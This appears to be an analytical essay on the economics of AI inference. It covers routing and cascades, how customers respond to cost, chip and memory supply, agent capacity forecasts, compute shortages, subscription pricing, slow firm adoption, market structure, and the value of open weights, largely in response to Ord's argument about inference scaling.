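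A company with mixed requests can use a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated that an ideal router choosing among 21 models would match the best single model's accuracy on 16 benchmarks at an average of 85 per cent lower cost. On TerminalBench, the cost per task would fall from $2.61 to 25 cents. The smallest saving, 59 per cent, was on a coding test with agents.

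Most of the researchers work for Martian, which sells routing. An ideal router always has advance information about which model will succeed, while a real one has to rely on predictions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews the results of RouteLLM, a 2024 router that chose between GPT-4 and a cheaper open model. RouteLLM cut costs by 73 per cent on a test of conversation, but only by 33 per cent on school arithmetic and 29 per cent on general knowledge. These savings came with some loss of quality. On arithmetic, RouteLLM kept about 87 per cent of GPT-4's score.

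Another method is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the request to a large model if its confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson found that sending every request straight to the large model was usually better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents, assuming delay cost nothing. When they priced delay at $30 an hour, the threshold rose to $10 because the large model was slow. One cascade did much better than the others and beat the large model alone even when mistakes cost thousands of dollars. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was fairly weak at mathematics but good at detecting its own wrong answers.

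Zellinger and Thomson recommend that businesses use the most powerful model for work that would otherwise take a person, because mistakes usually cost more than inference. Suppose the best model costs 3 cents per request and a cheaper arrangement saves 85 per cent of that, or about 2.5 cents. If the cheaper arrangement makes one more mistake in every thousand requests, and each mistake costs $100, the mistakes add 10 cents per request. The saving would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost less than about $25. A router should therefore consider how much a mistake would matter as well as how hard the request looks. It might send an easy-looking question about a drug dose to the expensive model and a difficult riddle asked for fun to a cheaper one.

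### Whether businesses respond to cost

If customers followed the rule, they would buy less of a task when its cost rose relative to its value. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using a million records from August 2025, drawn from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude and pay by the token. Anthropic sorted the records by task, using a US government list of job tasks, and compared each task's average cost with how often it appeared.

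Among tasks within the same broad occupation, a 1 per cent higher cost went with 0.29 per cent less use, after adjusting for how people work with Claude on them. Across all occupations, customers seemed to prefer expensive tasks. Those typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks but made up 44 per cent of the records, probably because Claude is good at programming and programmers can easily connect it to their work.

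If the figure described how customers react to a price change, a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by only about 3 per cent. A tenfold price rise would cut use by only about half, so customers would spend about five times as much in total. This would be hard to reconcile with Ord's expectation that high costs will confine a capability to valuable tasks.

The figure doesn't measure how customers react to a price change, because Anthropic's prices didn't change in the comparison. Some tasks cost more than others because they took more tokens, and those tasks may also be more valuable, which would hide some of the effect of cost. Each record is a single exchange, so a long session can count several times. The researchers call their result preliminary and say they didn't study whether customers would switch to a cheaper competitor.

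More importantly, tasks that nobody can afford don't appear in the data. Customers had already decided that every task in the sample was worth paying for, and their costs didn't vary much. Output at the 90th percentile of tasks was just over four times as long as at the 10th, whereas Ord is concerned with costs that multiply by a hundred or a thousand.

Customers would also respond weakly to price if most of them pay far less than the work is worth to them. A business that gets $50 of value from a 50-cent task won't drop it when the price doubles, but it might if the price rose to $60. The August 2025 data therefore suggest that cost wasn't limiting much of what businesses were then doing with Claude, but they don't show what would happen to tasks whose cost is close to their value.

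## What recurring costs mean for adoption, access and the AI business

Ord concludes that capability that depends on heavy inference will spread slowly, partly because of its price and partly because every answer occupies chips, which are in limited supply at any given time.

### Fewer copies from the same chips

When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the training chips to run copies of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips behind GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies at once, each writing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects millions of copies of a model trained around 2027. The number depends on how much work each copy has to do:

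copies = total chip capacity ÷ capacity used by each copy

Ord considers a model that needs 100 times as much inference per task as an equally capable model that owes its ability to training. The same chips can then handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once, so in the GPT-4 example, 300,000 copies would become 3,000. Ord notes that one could also think of this as the same number of copies running a hundred times more slowly. Either way, the chips finish a hundredth as much work in a day.

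The first AI systems to match people at a job may also cost more than those people. Suppose a job pays $50 an hour and the first system able to do it costs $500 an hour to run. Most employers would keep their staff and use the system only where speed mattered a great deal. If prices fell 5- to 13-fold a year, as the main per-task studies found, the system's cost would fall to $50 an hour in 11 to 17 months. Employers would probably wait somewhat longer, since the saving must also justify the trouble of reorganising the work.

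A high starting cost also delays a feedback loop. If a system costs much less than human labour from the start, its owner can sell the work at a large profit and use the money to buy more chips and run more copies, which earn more profit. Ord sees some advantage in the delay, because policymakers could watch demonstrations and researchers could study the system's safety before it changed the economy.

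The number of copies also recovers over time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year. If better algorithms also cut the computation per task 3.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for science questions, the number of copies grows about 11-fold a year. That would make up a hundredfold shortfall in about two years, compared with almost four without the better algorithms. Both figures assume that the new chips go to this work, although developers will want many of them for newer models.

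A single developer can grow faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world total at about 3.3-fold a year. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a company with a valuable product still has other buyers to outbid. As the leading developers' share grows, they have less room to expand this way.

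### How many agents the coming chips could run

Ord's calculation needs an estimate of supply, because a hundredth of a very large number can still be large. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like the one behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

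The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, limits how many AI chips can be made. Epoch AI therefore used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they could equip. It then multiplied that number by how many agents one such chip can run at once.

An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. The 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

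The estimated number of agents depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* an estimate of 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. Those 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, so there will hardly be a shortage of copies for tasks that DeepSeek's model can do well enough.

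If the next improvement in frontier models came from using 100 times as much inference per task (Ord's factor), the same chips would supply as many hours of work as 1.4 to 7.2 million full-time workers. That would matter to particular industries, but it is at most about 7 per cent of the hours that American knowledge workers put in.

Some users already put many agents on one task. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematics problem for a few days. At 10,000 agents per problem, the chips shipped through 2027 could handle 3,300 to 17,100 such problems at once.

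The estimate is an upper limit in some respects. It assigns all the chips to running agents, although developers also need them for training, and delays in building data centres could keep some idle. Hours are also a poor measure of useful work. An agent can work much faster than a person, so counting hours can understate its output, but it may also do the work badly or not at all. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes this point about an earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers. That number would not mean 7 million lost jobs, because people can do many tasks that current AI systems can't do with any amount of inference.

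Demand may also grow too slowly to pay for all these agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If the higher figures correspond to the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents, customers would be paying around $50 for each hour an agent runs, which is more than many uses are worth. Unless demand grows faster than it has recently, companies would have to cut prices to keep the chips in use, and Li and Bye consider a glut possible.

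### Whether demand will outrun supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* pointed to the opposite danger. It estimated how much text the world's chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The calculation included 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, or roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

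Running a model has two stages. First the chips process the whole input at once, and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Then they write the output one token at a time, fetching the weights and the stored context from memory for every token, so memory speed is usually the bottleneck. Epoch AI assumed that each stage takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement. It also assumed that providers overlap the two stages to use idle capacity, and that they use speculative decoding.

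To correct for the inefficiency of real systems, Epoch AI fitted its formula to 111 test runs of a similar model. In the best fit, the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output of all the chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
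| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The same chips produce one-fortieth as much output when each request has 128,000 tokens of context instead of 8,000. Agents tend to accumulate long contexts, so a shift from chat to agents can strain chip supply even if total output stays the same.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculated what it would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta do. With around 30 million engineers worldwide, about 47 per cent of whom use AI every day, demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Google's token count and an outside estimate for all providers had both grown about tenfold in a year.

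If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand grows about 2.9-fold a year relative to supply. At that rate, demand would catch up with the supply in the middle row of the table, initially 6 billion tokens per second, in four or five months if it started at the top of the estimated range, or in a little over three years if it started at the bottom. For the longest contexts, the upper estimate of demand was already eight times what the chips could supply.

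The range is so wide that any date for a shortage is close to a guess. The supply figure leaves out the other 60 per cent of computing capacity but includes chips that developers use for training. The demand figures mix large and small models, and many of the tokens counted don't need a trillion-parameter model.

Token counts can also exaggerate the growth in demand because agents keep rereading the same text. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and people used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from cached text, which costs much less to process than new input, although the chips still have to hold it in memory.

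Supply for agents has grown faster than the May analysis assumed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for requests with long stored contexts grew 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports a 90 per cent interval of 4.2- to 5.1-fold, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Replacing an H200 chip with a GB300 raised inference capacity eightfold, but moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should raise it only about 2.2-fold. If demand grew tenfold a year, supply would fall behind even if it kept growing 4.6-fold.

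A shortage in 2026 and a glut at the end of 2027 could both happen, because chips take years to plan and install while demand can change within months. The two forecasts also measure demand in different units, with May's in tokens and October's in dollars. If the price per token falls, the number of tokens can grow much faster than revenue.

### How scarcity keeps prices up

A more efficient model lets a provider serve each request with fewer chips, which should lower the price. But when chips are scarce, chip owners may get the benefit instead.

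Suppose 100 chip-hours are available each day. Buyers have 500 tasks worth $10 each and thousands worth $2 each, and each task at first takes one chip-hour. The price settles at the value of the least valuable task that still gets a chip.

| Tasks per chip-hour | Tasks completed per day | Price per task | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | 300 | $10 | $30 |
| 9 | 900 | $2 | $18 |

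The first tripling of efficiency doesn't lower the price, because 200 buyers with $10 tasks are still waiting, but it lets three times as many people use the service. The price falls only after the second tripling, when the $10 tasks run out.

The market in 2026 had some features of the middle row. Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Nvidia's H100 chip is worth more than it was three years earlier. Computer hardware normally loses value as better chips arrive, but an old chip can gain value if newer models do more valuable work on it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) said that computing costs were plummeting but usage was rising even faster, so total spending went up. Large technology companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year on data centres and equipment,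 which still wasn't enough to meet demand.

More money would not quickly solve this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Memory may be a tighter limit, since the manufacturer Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

However, scarcity hasn't stopped older capabilities from getting cheaper. The cost of answering a given science question kept falling into the summer of 2026, because small new models could do what only large ones had done before. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to small ones. Zhu's index of list prices stopped falling in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with scarce chips. But the index also depends on which models companies release, so the pause is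 weak evidence of a shortage.

### Caps, quotas and flat fees

If cost is limiting what people do with AI, the limits companies set on its use should reflect that. Some of Apple's software engineers are reportedly allowed to use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculates that this buys around 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, plus the input that usually accompanies them. $300 is almost a third of an engineer's daily pay at Ord's figure of $120 an hour.

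The cap shows that Apple doesn't want to pay for unlimited use, but it doesn't show that many engineers would use more. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is around 1 million output tokens per person per day, a fifth of Apple's limit. A cap can also protect a company from mistakes, such as an agent left running in a loop overnight.

At list prices for Opus 4.7, Meta's use would have cost about $60 per employee per day, or roughly $150 million for the month. Meta has its own models and presumably paid much less, but it was evidently willing to devote a lot of computing capacity to its staff's requests.

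Flat subscriptions create a different problem, because every subscriber pays the same but the heaviest users may cost the provider hundreds of times as much as the lightest. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, nine subscribers in ten use $5 worth of computation, and the tenth uses $200 worth. The average cost is then $24.50, so the provider loses an average of $4.50 per subscriber even though it makes money on most of them. An engineer who used Apple's full allowance over an eight-hour day would spend $20 in about half an hour.

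Providers can deal with this by charging for use, limiting it or selling heavy users a more expensive subscription. Businesses that connect their own software to a model already pay by the token. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most large providers had kept the prices of their basic subscriptions and added more expensive ones, such as OpenAI's $200 plan alongside its $20 one. Anthropic had also reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use Claude at other times. A flat fee with a quota is in effect a prepaid allowance, so subscriptions had moved some way towards billing by use even where the monthly price stayed the same.

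Lower quotas at peak hours limit use, but they are better evidence that chips are scarce than that customers are unwilling to pay. If high prices were keeping customers away, Anthropic would have spare capacity and no reason to shift use to off-peak hours.

Pressure on flat fees will probably grow because more of the spending now goes to agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. A person can read only so many answers in a day, which roughly limits what a chat subscriber costs, but agents have no such limit.

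### Rising revenue and slow adoption

The AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that many customers are paying willingly. Stewart gives annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has been growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, where it rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue at the leading developers has grown about fivefold a year, faster than either company's compute spending, so they have not had to keep spending more on compute for each dollar they earn.

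Ord could accept all of this. A market in which programmers spend a lot and most people spend little looks much like the one he predicts, and revenue figures leave out tasks that customers decided were too expensive.

OpenAI's researchers are an unusually good test because their employer runs the models. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62 per cent from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the list price of the median researcher's AI use was 2.5 times the cost of an engineer.

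The researchers don't pay these bills, and list prices overstate what the computation costs OpenAI. But the researchers also said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30 per cent of their team's computing capacity and 40 per cent of its staff. People may overstate what they would sacrifice in a hypothetical case, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Even so, researchers willing to give up that much clearly don't regard the agents as overpriced.

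The same researchers' experience also suggests that something other than cost is the main limit on what agents do. Although these researchers are the industry's heaviest users of inference, agents completed only 46 per cent of their tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that serves models to customers.

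Other employers face the same difficulty. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A cheaper model would not have replaced anyone if it still fell short of that standard.

Adoption across the economy has grown much more slowly than revenue. According to the US Census Bureau, about 18 per cent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If revenue followed its fivefold yearly trend over those eight months, it nearly tripled, while the share of firms using AI rose by only about a fifth. So most of the revenue growth probably came from customers who already used AI and began to use more.

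Inference costs probably don't explain why the other 78 per cent of firms don't use AI. A firm counts as a user whether it spends $20 a month or $20 million, and almost any firm can afford $20. It's more likely that managers don't see a use for AI, the firm's data and software aren't ready, nobody has time to set it up, or the firm doesn't trust the results. The survey isn't designed to detect Ord's effect, which would show up as firms using AI for easy tasks but not for demanding ones.

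Large companies seem to be moving faster. In a McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Large companies can afford bigger bills, but they also have staff to connect agents to their systems and more work over which to spread the cost of connecting them. The survey doesn't show how much each of these advantages matters.

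### Better results for those who pay more

When progress came mainly from training, a customer with $20 a month could use much the same model as a large bank. Ord argues that inference scaling ended this equality, because users with more money can now get better answers from the same model. He notes that OpenAI charges ten times as much for the subscription that includes its most inference-intensive models. If chips become scarcer, the difference may grow, as providers reserve their largest models for customers with the most valuable work.

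Diminishing returns reduce richer users' advantage, since the last step up in effort often adds almost nothing. Poorer users also catch up. Even if prices fall only fivefold a year, something that costs $200 a month today would cost $20 within a year and a half. Someone who wants help with a tax return loses little by having last year's best model.

Catching up later helps less when people are competing. Suppose two sides in a lawsuit both use AI to search a million documents for contradictions, and one can afford ten times as much inference. If that side finds the decisive email, being able to run the same search cheaply next year won't help the other side. The same is true of investors trading against each other, or of a small company trying to find a fault in its software before an attacker does. Even if both sides have much better tools than they had a year earlier, the poorer one may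 still lose more often.

Access wouldn't necessarily be more equal if developers could improve models only through training. They might charge so much for the best model that some customers couldn't use it at all. An effort setting at least lets a small buyer pay for the best performance on one important question and use a cheaper setting for everything else.

### A business with higher running costs than software

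A software company spends heavily on writing a program and very little on each additional customer. The largest company can therefore charge less than its rivals, because it spreads its development costs over the most customers. Ord observes that selling language models had worked in much the same way. If the next hundredfold increase in compute went into inference instead of training, more of the cost would come from serving each customer. He thinks this might let smaller companies compete.

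So far, Anthropic's accounts show the opposite trend. According to its prospectus, serving paying customers cost about 88 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only about 15 per cent in the first half of 2026. The later figure is much closer to that of a software business than to that of a business dominated by running costs. It makes Anthropic's position look somewhat better than it was, because the company's capacity was full and it would have needed more chips to serve many more customers.

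High running costs wouldn't necessarily help small companies anyway, since running a model has economies of scale of its own. The chips have to read a model's weights from memory for every token they write, and one reading can serve many users at once. In the theoretical version of Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack of 72 chips serving B users takes this long to produce an answer for each of them:

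time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

With 87 users, the rack takes about 10.5 milliseconds per answer. With 869 users it takes 1.5, a seventh as long, and adding more users beyond that doesn't help. This weakens the rule that higher volume can't offset inference costs, but only for a provider too small to keep its racks full. A company with a few hundred busy users would be at a serious disadvantage, but one with a hundred full racks would save no more per answer than one with ten.

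Large companies can also order chips years ahead and promise to spend tens of billions of dollars, which gives them an advantage when supply is short. They still spend more on developing models than on serving them, and a smaller competitor would need that money too, unless it used somebody else's model.

Ord also expects inference to affect where companies build data centres. A large training run works best with its chips in one place, but a provider can spread customers' requests over many sites. That would make it easier to find enough electricity, because no single site would need so much. It would also make it harder for governments to oversee AI by watching the largest data centres.

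### What free weights are worth

Ord argues that an open-weight model is worth less to its users if it needs a lot of inference, because they get the weights for free but still have to pay to run them. The same reasoning applies to theft, since someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but saves only a small part of the total if running it is the main expense.

That argument rests on comparing the weights with the cost of computation, but a customer compares an open model with the price of a closed one, which includes a profit margin on every token. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models have a gross margin of around 50 per cent, while providers serve Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If an answer takes 5 cents of computation and the closed model's owner charges 10, an equally good and equally efficient open model saves the customer 5 cents. If both models need 100 times as much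 computation, the prices are $5 and $10, and the customer saves $5, which is the same share of the bill but a much stronger reason to switch.

In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens from its developer, while GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Kimi K2.6 scored 8 points lower than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly level with GPT-5, which was then nine months old. Customers who could accept that gap had a much cheaper option, although a lower price per token saves less if the weaker model needs more tokens or more attempts.

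Few of these customers would want to run the model themselves, because running a large model on underused hardware is expensive. Most would buy access from a company that hosts it for many users. Free weights therefore benefit customers mainly by letting several hosts compete. They also put downward pressure on the price of closed models, which helps people who never use an open one.

High running costs may be an opportunity for developers who give their weights away, because they can charge for running the model. But they have to compete with other hosts that never paid to develop it, and the business hasn't made them rich. Six leading Chinese AI companies, in a market where many developers publish their weights, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

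Ord points out that inference scaling makes free or stolen weights more dangerous when someone wants help with a chemical or biological weapon, because that person needs good answers to only a few questions and can afford to spend far more on each than an ordinary user would. Inference scaling also complicates laws that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute. For example, Ord says a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. He acknowledges that current methods often stop improving long before that. Where they do, even a well-funded attacker would need a better model.
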